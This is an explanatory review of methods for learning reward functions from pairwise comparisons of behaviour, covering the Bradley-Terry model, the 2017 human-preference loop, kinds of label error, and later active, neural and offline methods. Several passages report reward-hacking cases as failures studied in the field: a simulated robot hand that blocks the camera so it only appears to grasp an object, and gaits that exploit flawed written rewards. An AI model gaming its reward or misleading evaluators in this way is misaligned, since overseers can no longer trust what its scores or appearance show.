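# Learning reward functions from comparisons of behaviour: methods, noisy labels and confidence weighting

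## Background: from comparing behaviours to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts over many steps, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximise its total reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. Preference-based reward learning instead learns this rule from comparisons. A labeller, who may be a person or a program standing in for one, judges which of two behaviours is better. A training procedure fits a reward function to many such judgements, and the agent learns to maximise the reward from that function. The method is most appealing when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily specify it or perform it themselves.

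### A robot learning to walk

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and researchers have long used it as a test problem. At every step the simulator supplies a *state*, which consists of the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and how fast each is changing. The agent then chooses an *action*, here a torque for each hip, knee and ankle. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. One run produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, perhaps a second or two of walking.

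The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory or segment. (Many algorithms discount later rewards slightly when they compute the return of a whole run.) With the default weights that the Farama Foundation publishes for Walker2d, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = 1\cdot v_t + 1\cdot h_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2,$$

where $v_t$ is forward speed, $h_t$ is 1 while the robot counts as "healthy" and 0 otherwise, and the last term is a small charge for large torques. Healthy means roughly upright: a torso that tips by more than one radian fails the test. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default.

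Under this formula, a robot that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1,000 points, and one that moves forward at one metre per second collects about 2,000, less a few points for torque. At that speed, it gets about 2,000 points whether it walks smoothly, hops on one leg, or shuffles with one leg dragging behind. Nobody who asked for a "walk" meant the shuffle, but the formula has no term that separates it from the other gaits.

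### Why written rewards miss

The obvious fix is to add more terms to the reward. *LocoFormer* (2025) trains one controller for many robot bodies. Its locomotion reward combines tracking of a commanded speed and turning rate with penalties on vertical motion, body rotation, deviation from a nominal height, joint acceleration and torque, plus a constant bonus for staying alive. Each term discourages some unwanted gait, but each also needs a weight, and together they can still allow an unwanted gait that nobody thought of.

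Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, gives two small examples from a simulated humanoid that he trained on a laptop. In the first, his reward for following a speed command had the form $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$ when the command was to stand still. This curve is flat near its peak. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still receives 0.85 of the maximum, so any slight advantage in balance from creeping forward outweighs the loss. The robot crept forward on every command to stand. In another stage, Bora removed a penalty on the waist joint, and the waist then sat at its 45-degree limit on every step. This policy logged a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often, so the fault was not visible in the training log. Both faults were simple to fix, but someone had to watch the robot to find them. These examples come from one developer and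 one line of training runs, so they serve only as illustration.

Better evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write and revise reward code. Its human study tested how reliably a high score indicates the intended behaviour. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid problems, nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the score that the benchmark's own reward assigns to success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training caused this, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable scores, so the flaw is in the written reward itself. The raters were only two of the paper's authors, which limits the evidence, but most people would probably also judge hopping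 while facing backwards to be an unnatural way to walk.

Even experienced practitioners find it hard to set reward weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Five of them saw the returns that their weights gave to pairs of example clips. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final choices landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between the clips, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials. The groups were small, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Since a measure of agreement with comparisons helped people choose weights, a natural next step is to fit the reward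 to the comparisons directly.

### Turning answers into a reward

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and gave more consistent answers. Part of the reason is that a rater who gives numerical scores has to hold a scale in memory, and the scale drifts. Comparisons also require less skill than demonstrations, since someone who could never control a robot's joints can still see which of two robots walks better. Two papers from 2011 brought such judgements into reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag learned robot behaviour from an expert's rankings of demonstrated policies. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained agents on rankings of actions instead of numerical rewards.

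Most later work follows the formulation that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Write $\hat r$ for the *reward model*, the function to be learned, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the return it predicts for a segment $\sigma$, that is, the sum of $\hat r$ over the segment's steps. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, then gives the probability that the labeller prefers segment 1:

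$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the *margin*, the difference between the two returns. The probability is one half when the returns are equal and approaches one as the margin grows. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings corresponds to a probability of winning.

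Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the labeller's actual answers come out as probable as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\big],$$

with $y = 1$ if the labeller chose segment 1, $y = 0$ if the labeller chose segment 2, and $y = 0.5$ for a declared tie. Training adds this up over all comparisons and adjusts the network to lower the total.

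If the reward model predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two clips of the walking robot, the margin is 1 and the formula gives $P = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeller also prefers the clip with return 3, and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeller prefers the other clip. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the comparison changes the network. With respect to the margin, the slope is $P - y$. Its size is 0.27 when the label agrees with the prediction, and training then widens the margin. When the label disagrees, the size is 0.73 and training narrows or reverses the margin. A surprising label therefore moves the reward model almost three times as much as an expected one. This is desirable if the label is right, but a wrong label has more influence than a correct one would have had. At a margin of 5, a reversed label gives a loss of about 5.01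 and a slope close to its maximum size of 1.

Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate, even when one clip is plainly better. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so no single label can add more than $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. A label that contradicts a very large margin also has almost no influence on the fit, because a random answer can explain it.

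The formula assumes that the labeller judges a clip only by the sum of the rewards at its steps, ignoring whatever came before or after it. Some researchers instead suppose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one available. The formula also fixes how sharply preference responds to return. Bewley and colleagues divide the margin by a temperature $\beta$, where a large $\beta$ describes a labeller whose choices are nearly random even when the returns differ a good deal.

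### The loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted the reward function and trained the agent at the same time.

1. The current policy controls the robot and records trajectories. At the start its behaviour is random, so the robot mostly falls over.
2. The program cuts the trajectories into clips of one to two seconds and chooses pairs to show. It keeps three reward models trained on different samples of the labels, draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and picks those on which the three models disagree most.
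3. A labeller watches each pair and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". Ties enter the data as $y = 0.5$, and the program discards the "can't tell" answers. An average answer took three to five seconds.
4. The program refits the reward models to all the comparisons so far (for the Atari games, to the latest 3,000), then normalises and averages their outputs.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the new policy supplies the next clips.

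The steps overlap, and the rate of questions falls as training proceeds. For the Walker robot, the contractors had written instructions to prefer the clip in which the joint connecting the three limbs moves further to the right or, if the distances are roughly equal, the clip in which the joint is higher. The researchers also removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task that did not come from the labellers.

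On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on the programmed reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as labels computed from that reward to equally efficient. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot, which helped training. Seven Atari games used more labels, 5,500 from humans for each game, and the results were mixed. The agent beat a standard algorithm at the driving game Enduro, where labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. At Qbert it never cleared the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each human-labelled curve was a single run, and the researchers did the labelling on two of the robotics tasks.

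In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat from about 900 human answers, which took less than an hour to collect. No benchmark reward existed for this task, so the evidence is a video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, also includes a backflip reward that its staff spent two hours writing. That reward produced a backflip too, but the staff considered it much less elegant than the one learned from human answers.

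### Four ways a label can mislead

The loop takes the labeller's answers as its only evidence about the goal. An answer can point the wrong way for quite different reasons.

A *slip* is an answer the labeller would take back, such as one caused by pressing the wrong key or a lapse of attention. In a *near-tie*, the two clips are almost equally good, such as two strides that differ by a centimetre, and the answer is close to a coin flip. Muslimani and colleagues' model of label errors likewise allows for evaluators who easily tell very different trajectories apart but struggle with similar ones.

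A *hidden difference* is one that matters but that the labeller has trouble seeing. In the best-known case, from OpenAI's announcement, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Forces can also be hard to see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot trained to scratch a patient's arm scored well on the benchmark's task reward while at one point pressing with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Human ratings of task completion in that study correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on a suite of robot-arm tasks such as pressing buttons, but at only 0.36 on the assistive tasks, where contact force matters. The correlation was lower still on the humanoid tasks, at 0.26, but the benchmark score there is itself a poor guide to walking, so the raters'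 difficulty in seeing differences doesn't fully explain the low figure.

The fourth kind is a *consistent preference for something other than the intended objective*. Suppose the people who commissioned the walker want speed, but a labeller reliably prefers the robot that stands taller. The labeller has missed nothing and has pressed the intended key every time. The Ant and Enduro results show that departing from the programmed reward can even help. This kind is hard to spot partly because we can't tell from the labels alone whether such a preference is a useful hint or a mistaken goal.

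More data can reduce the errors caused by slips and near-ties. If a labeller presses the wrong key on one answer in ten, independently each time, a majority of three answers to the same question is wrong about 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.9%. Slips still bias a plain Bradley-Terry fit. When the true preference is certain, answers split 90 to 10, so the fitted margin for that pair settles near $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ however large it should be, though its sign stays right. Near-ties do less harm because the formula predicts a nearly even split for a small margin. Averaged over many comparisons, these answers give correct information, and an error on any one such pair concerns two behaviours of almost equal worth. A "tie" button, longer clips, or pairs that differ more also help.

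Neither remedy necessarily works on the other two kinds of error. If a thousand people watch the robot hand through the same camera, they will all make the same mistake, and their labels will only reinforce it in the reward model. OpenAI helped its labellers judge depth by adding thick white lines to the scene. That counts as a better question, but somebody had to know what the labellers couldn't see before asking it. A labeller's consistent preference for tall robots is even harder to correct, because additional answers only make the reward model match that preference more closely. Experiments with simulated labellers usually add errors by a rule, and what they can show depends on which of these four kinds of error the rule imitates.

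The 2017 robotics results provide little evidence about differences in behaviour that labellers cannot see. The programmed rewards penalised large torques, which are invisible to labellers, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque terms before measuring performance. This was a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but it meant that the score ignored something an engineer with a real robot would care about.

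### Three gaps between the objective and the agent

Misleading labels account for only part of the gap between what people want and what a trained robot does. The gap has three parts, and each can grow or shrink independently of the others.

All four kinds of misleading label create a gap between the labels and the intended objective. Statistics on the labels can reveal slips and near-ties, which show up as inconsistent answers. Hidden differences and mistaken goals can leave the answers consistent, so finding them takes information from outside the data, such as a force sensor, a second camera angle or a conversation with whoever set the task.

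The gap between the *reward model and the labels* is the easiest to measure, by withholding some comparisons from training and checking how well the model predicts them. Christiano and colleagues withheld about 37% for each of their models and used the result to tune the fit. A model can predict the labels poorly because there are too few of them or because the network is badly suited to the task. Good predictions on withheld pairs are evidence only about behaviours like those in the pairs.

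The gap between the *policy and the reward model* appears once training begins. The policy may fail to find high-reward behaviour. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anyone, so even a perfect reward gives it little to learn from. The policy may also reach behaviour that the reward model scores highly but no labeller has ever seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their Pong labels at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once feedback stops, the reward model has to extrapolate to situations for which it has no labels, and the policy moves towards behaviour whose reward it overestimates. The training loop addresses this by continuing to collect labels as the policy changes.

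Most experiments in this field report only the trained policy's return under the benchmark's programmed reward. This return combines the effects of the three gaps, so a poor score does not show which one caused it. Using it also assumes that the programmed reward matches the intended objective, but on the humanoid benchmark a robot hopping backwards would have scored well.

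## Methods that assume reliable comparisons

The 2017 loop needed hundreds of answers for a simulated robot and thousands for an Atari game. Many later methods try to need fewer, usually by assuming something extra, for example that the reward is a weighted sum of a few terms or that plenty of recorded behaviour already exists. Most of these methods allow for the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts when two returns are close, but none tries to detect whether a particular answer is wrong.

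### Linear rewards over hand-chosen features

The approach that needs the fewest answers goes back to Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues' *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), whose test case was a simulated self-driving car. A designer first lists features that might matter, such as speed or distance from other cars. The reward of a segment is then a weighted sum,

$$R(\sigma) = w^\top \Phi(\sigma) = w_1\Phi_1(\sigma) + \dots + w_n\Phi_n(\sigma),$$

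where $\Phi(\sigma)$ holds the measured features and $w$ holds the unknown weights. Learning the reward now means finding a handful of numbers. If the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ and makes no mistake, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\sigma^1) - \Phi(\sigma^2)\big) > 0.$$

This inequality rules out the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin. The plane for a good question passes through the middle of the remaining region.

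In the walking robot example, the two features are distance covered in metres and average torso height in units of 10 centimetres. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no preference, so only their direction matters, and the possible directions form a circle. In the first question, clip A goes one metre further than clip B and its torso is 10 centimetres higher. The labeller picks A, so $w_1 + w_2 > 0$, which leaves half the circle. In the second, clip C goes one metre further than clip D, but its torso is 10 centimetres lower. The labeller picks C, so $w_1 > w_2$, which leaves a quarter of the circle, centred on the weights that reward distance alone. A third question with equal distances and different heights would halve that region again and show whether greater height raises or lowers the reward.

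Real labellers make mistakes, so most programs keep a probability for each weight vector and update it by Bayes' rule, $p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\,p(w)$, with the Bradley-Terry formula supplying the first factor. With just four candidates, all equally likely at the start, the same two answers give these results:

| Weights (distance, height) | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing C | Belief after both answers |
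|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| (0, −1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

If $(1, 0)$ is correct and the labeller answers the second question wrongly, its probability falls to 0.20, and later answers can restore it. Under the strict inequalities, the same mistake would eliminate it permanently. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, accept that risk in exchange for speed. Their method treats each answer as a hard constraint and needs on the order of $n \log \kappa$ questions, where $n$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ grows with the precision required. They count it as an advantage that the constraints can never conflict, which is true because each new plane passes through the remaining region, so either answer leaves part of it. This also means that a wrong answer never shows up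 as a contradiction.

### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues chose the question guaranteed to remove the most probability from the space of weights, whichever way the labeller answered. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the procedure in detail. The program draws many weight vectors from the current distribution over weights, then searches for the pair of trajectories that best meets this criterion. The labeller has to wait during the search, so Bıyık and Sadigh proposed asking questions in batches. Picking the top few questions separately tends to produce near-duplicates, so one of their methods repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. Batches shorten the wait but require more questions in total, because the program chooses every question in a batch before it has any of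 that batch's answers.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) also proves that the removal rule gives the best possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. This is a flaw because a labeller can't choose between them, and the rule treats that uncertainty as uncertainty about the weights. The rule works in practice partly because the search gets stuck at other questions first. Those questions can still be hard to answer. In the paper's example, a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

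Their remedy is to maximise the *information gain*,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unsure the program is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the labeller would be, averaged over the possible weights. With the four candidates above, an opening question about two identical clips gains nothing, because both terms equal one bit. Clips that differ by one unit on each feature gain about 0.16 bits, and clips that differ by three units gain about 0.72. The removal rule scores all three questions equally. Information gain therefore steers away from near-ties, and it does so before anyone has given a bad answer.

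Knowing the weights precisely is only a means to good behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites earlier work showing that rules for choosing questions based on uncertainty about the weights can be suboptimal. Two quite different weight vectors may lead to the same best route, in which case a question that separates them does not improve the choice of route.

### Changing the scene as well as the question

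The scene limits what a comparison can reveal. For example, if no path in a simulated city crosses grass, comparing routes cannot show whether the labeller minds grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the scene as well as the trajectories. It draws weight vectors from its current belief distribution, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans a trajectory for each as though its weights were correct. It then computes the information gain for every pair of these trajectories. An outer search repeats these steps in different scenes, changing the wind in Lunar Lander, the objects on a table, or the road surfaces along a delivery route, and keeps the most informative combination of scene and trajectory pair.

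With ten simulated users, the reward CRED learned correlated with the true one at 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 in the delivery task. The correlation passed 0.95 within four questions in Lunar Lander and within ten on the tabletop. In a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method, CRED's median correlation was 0.97 on the tabletop and 0.78 for deliveries. A baseline that showed behaviour based on the average of the current belief reached 0.51 and 0.38. Another baseline, which used random trajectories in random scenes, reached 0.75 and 0.57, though its difference from CRED on the tabletop was not statistically significant. Participants found CRED's questions easier to answer.

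These are impressive numbers for six answers, but the researchers had told the participants to prefer behaviour that kept the coffee cup away from electronics and avoided asphalt roads. They had also defined the "true" weights over the same features that the program used. The study therefore shows that people can convey a preference quickly when the features can represent it. It doesn't test whether the features cover what people would want without instructions.

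This approach mainly assumes that the chosen features can express what the person cares about. Weights on distance and height, for example, can't express a dislike of the robot dragging one leg. Further questions would still narrow the belief about the weights, but around those that fit the answers best, even though none fit well. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) addresses this problem by using comparisons to learn the features as well as the weights.

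Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models to list the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they turn a task description into a few short programs, each measuring one feature with a guessed range. The method then generates synthetic trajectories by drawing a value for every feature from its range. For a pandemic policy, the labeller might compare few critical cases under a long strict lockdown with more cases under lighter rules. Each pair differs in at most two features, to keep the comparison manageable. Nobody has to run an agent to produce the pairs, which is an advantage when the agent would be giving insulin to patients.

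This format could also help with hidden differences such as contact force, which a labeller can't see in a video but can read as a number if someone has included it. However, some invented trajectories are physically impossible. The experiments also used labels from a programmed reward or a language model, so they don't show how well people answer such questions.

### Neural reward models trained alongside the agent

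A neural network can learn features from states and actions, so nobody has to list them. This requires more comparisons, and the agent has to keep running to supply new clips. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the outline of the 2017 loop but changed how the agent gathers and reuses experience.

1. Before any questions, the agent explores without a task. Its temporary reward is $\log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k}\rVert$, where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited, so unfamiliar states pay more. The first clips then show varied movements instead of one fall after another.
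2. A labeller compares pairs of short clips, and the program fits three reward models (an *ensemble*), as in 2017.
3. Whenever the reward models change, the program recomputes the reward of every step in its store of past experience.
4. The policy trains on that store, adds new behaviour to it, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The third step, relabelling, solves a problem that had led Christiano and colleagues to use less efficient algorithms. *Off-policy* algorithms need much less simulation because they reuse old experience, but each old step carries the reward that an earlier reward model gave it. If the first model gave a crouch 0.8 and the latest gives it 0.1, a policy trained without relabelling would learn from both figures. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance substantially, and exploring beforehand improved it further.

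Lee and colleagues compared three ways of choosing pairs: at random, by disagreement as in the 2017 loop, or by how close the predicted probability is to one half. They used the last rule, called entropy sampling, by default. Both uncertainty rules beat random choice on the four-legged walker, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks.

The difference between the two rules matters more with a human labeller. If all three reward models predict exactly 0.5 for a pair, entropy is at its maximum but disagreement is zero. The models may agree because the clips are equally good. Entropy sampling therefore tends to favour near-ties, much like the removal rule that Bıyık and colleagues criticised. The main experiments could not reveal this drawback because a program used the benchmark's reward to answer every question correctly, however small the margin.

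With 1,400 such answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on the programmed reward in three locomotion tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on that reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the programmed reward in six robot-arm tasks.

Those results show that the method can recover a known reward. To test whether it can also improve on one, the researchers answered the comparison questions themselves. An agent trained on the benchmark's Walker reward had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human answers, the agent walked on two. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 answers, compared with about 900 in 2017. The evidence is again a handful of videos, and the labellers had designed the method, but the Walker result shows that comparisons can correct a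 flawed benchmark reward.

Two extensions of PEBBLE from 2022 try to further reduce the number of answers needed from labellers. *SURF*, by Park, Seo and colleagues, takes pairs that no labeller has seen and, when the reward model's predicted probability for one side is above a high threshold, adds that prediction to the training data as if it were an answer. These *pseudo-labels* help if confident predictions are usually right. However, if the early answers have led the reward model to score tall robots higher, pseudo-labels will extend that pattern to pairs that a person might have judged differently. SURF also crops clips at random and keeps their labels, on the assumption that a slightly shorter clip would have received the same answer.

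*RUNE*, by Liang, Shu and colleagues, uses the ensemble to guide exploration. The agent receives

$$r_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\mathrm{sd}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the ensemble's predicted rewards, $\mathrm{sd}$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ shrinks as training proceeds. A step for which three models predict 1, 1 and 1 earns no bonus. A step for which they predict 0, 1 and 2 has the same average but a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the agent has some reason to go back there, and the labeller is more likely to see it in a later question. The method relies on disagreement to reveal ignorance. Networks trained on the same answers can also agree on a wrong prediction, and then no bonus draws attention to it.

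### Fixed datasets and the credit-assignment problem

All of these methods need an agent that can keep trying things, which is slow or dangerous with many real machines. *Offline* methods use a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead. Labellers compare some of the recorded segments, and a reward model fitted to their comparisons assigns a reward to every recorded step. A policy then learns from the recordings and these rewards without acting in the world. The drawback is that labellers cannot compare the new policy's behaviour while it is training, so the recordings have to cover whatever matters.

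With a few hundred labels on such data, *credit assignment* becomes a serious difficulty. One label on a whole segment does not say which step earned it. Consider a 50-step segment in which a robot arm closes a box, and suppose the labeller prefers it because the lid drops into place at step 40. One reward model might give a full point to that step and nothing to the others. Another might give 0.02 points to every step. Both predict a return of 1, so this comparison fits them equally well. Training on the first segment's label pushes the predicted reward of each step by the same amount,

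$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t,a_t)} = P - y \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Other comparisons can distinguish the two models, since an arm also reaches towards boxes that it never closes, but a set of only 100 labels may include too few of these comparisons. The choice of model affects the policy, because with a nearly flat reward function the arm receives almost as much reward for hovering over the box as for closing it.

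Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this flatness in an ordinary reward model. Its predictions for a box-closing segment barely changed from step to step, while the programmed reward varied a lot. In a task where the arm pulls out a peg, more than 40% of steps had a programmed reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the model's predictions were around 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say stops pushing two segments apart once the better one has the higher return. In fact, the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and the equal push on every step is probably a larger part of the explanation.

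The *Preference Transformer*, which Kim, Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t.$$

A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, computes both the weights and the rewards. The reward at one step can depend on earlier steps in the segment, which helps when order matters, such as when a robot must pick up a cup before pouring from it. The weights can also concentrate on a few decisive moments. But they are learned from labels on whole segments, so the labels don't directly show whether the network has picked the right moments. In the box-closing task, Gao and colleagues found that the transformer's rewards varied more than the ordinary model's but still differed considerably from the programmed reward.

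Their own method, Search-Based Preference Weighting or SPW, gets the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step in a labelled segment, the program finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. The weights are then

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{-d_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. For a three-step segment with distances 0.1, 1 and 2, a $\tau$ of 0.7 gives weights of about 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. The reward at the first step then accounts for most of the segment's return, and the label mostly changes the prediction for that step.

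SPW's weights add up to one within each segment and determine which steps the label is attributed to. Some methods instead put a confidence weight on each whole comparison, which multiplies its loss and determines how much its label counts. When a label is mistaken, SPW still attributes it to particular steps and has no way to reduce its influence.

Gao and colleagues tested the methods on eight robot-arm tasks. They avoided a popular set of offline benchmarks because earlier work had shown that agents can score well there even with incorrect rewards. With 200 labels, the average success rate was about 42% for the ordinary reward model, 50% for the Preference Transformer, 56% for *LiRE*, which ranks lists of segments, and 69% for SPW. The ordinary model did no better with 200 labels than with 100, where it averaged 45%. Results on individual tasks often varied by more than ten percentage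 points between runs.

SPW had an advantage in this comparison because it received a demonstration and the other three methods did not. But the demonstration alone does not explain its results. On the box-closing task with 100 labels, SPW succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 18% for copying the demonstration and 2% for the ordinary reward model. With 200 human labels on the same task, SPW succeeded 56% of the time and the Preference Transformer 19%.

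The weighting rule assumes that the steps most like the expert's are the ones that matter, which is plausible for closing a box. The rule may work badly when a labeller rejects a segment because it contains a mistake. If the arm hits the table, that step probably doesn't resemble anything in the demonstration and so receives little weight, even though it was the reason the labeller rejected the segment.

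### Learning a policy without a separate reward model

Some offline methods skip the separate reward model. *Inverse preference learning*, which Hejna and Sadigh proposed in 2023, trains a network for $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If $V(s')$ is the corresponding value of the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, then

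$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Every $Q$ therefore implies a reward at each step. The method adds up these implied rewards over a segment, puts the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts $Q$ to fit the labels. This removes one network, but it did not help in tests by Gao and colleagues, where the method averaged a 29% success rate with 200 labels. They were comparing it with their own method, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

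*Contrastive preference learning*, by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), assumes that people judge by regret instead of return. Regret depends on how good each action was in the situation where the robot took it. For example, one clip might show a fallen robot skilfully getting up, and another an upright robot stumbling but staying on its feet. The second clip has the higher return if return is based on time spent upright, but the first can have lower regret because the fallen robot chose better actions for its situation.

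In a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action over the policy's average behaviour equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. The probability of preferring segment 1 can then depend directly on the policy:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A^1 - A^2)}}, \qquad A^i = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t).$$

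Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to the actions in the other segment. It resembles ordinary classification and needs no reinforcement-learning step afterwards.

Both methods remove the separate reward model, which makes failures harder to locate. With a separate reward model, an engineer can check how well it fits the labels and then check the policy's training. Contrastive preference learning uses one network for both steps, so a bad policy could result from bad labels, a poor fit, or people judging by something other than regret.

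### Representations learned before any labels

A newer method learns most of what the agent needs from unlabelled recordings and uses the comparisons only to identify the task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) start with recordings of exploratory behaviour without rewards, and use them to train two networks to predict where actions lead. One network maps each state $s$ to a vector $B(s)$, and the other maps a state $s$, an action $a$ and a task vector $z$ to a vector $F(s,a,z)$. The product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ approximates how often the agent will later visit state $s'$, with visits further in the future counting less.

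The arrangement is useful because the value of an action for task $z$ is then simply $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Anyone who knows $z$ can obtain a policy by choosing the action with the highest value. Comparisons supply $z$ through a familiar formula. If $\bar B(\sigma)$ is the average of $B(s)$ over a segment, then, up to scaling,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z^\top(\bar B(\sigma^1) - \bar B(\sigma^2))}}.$$

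Fitting $z$ with $B$ fixed is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. A second stage then adjusts the networks together with $z$.

In practice $z^\top B(s)$ works as a reward model, although Yang and colleagues describe this as learning without one. It has the same linear form that Sadigh and colleagues used, but the features are learned rather than chosen by hand, and there are typically a few hundred weights rather than a handful. Nobody has to list the features in advance, but it is much harder to inspect them and notice that one, such as contact force, is missing.

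With 2,000 simulated answers on poor-quality recordings, the full method averaged 763 on four Walker tasks, where an episode can earn at most 1,000. The best of five earlier offline methods averaged 254. On a four-legged robot, the figures were 847 and 631. In a related test on that robot, cutting the answers from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Results with human labels were closer. The method scored 70 against an earlier method's 76 on one pen-turning dataset and 89 against 75 on another, and it roughly tied with LiRE on a button-pressing task.

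The worst result came from a simple task in which a point must move to one corner of a square. The method scored above 590 for three of the corners but only 6 for the bottom right, where one earlier method scored 78. The recordings seldom reached that corner, and Yang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to this and to the limited information in the comparisons.

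## Weighting comparisons and labellers by confidence

A standard Bradley-Terry fit treats every answer as equally good evidence, though experimenters often have reason to treat answers differently. For example, one labeller may have taken ten seconds to decide, another may keep contradicting colleagues, and some pairs may show behaviour that few other comparisons cover. Many methods turn this kind of knowledge into a confidence weight, whose effect depends on what it measures and where it enters the formula.

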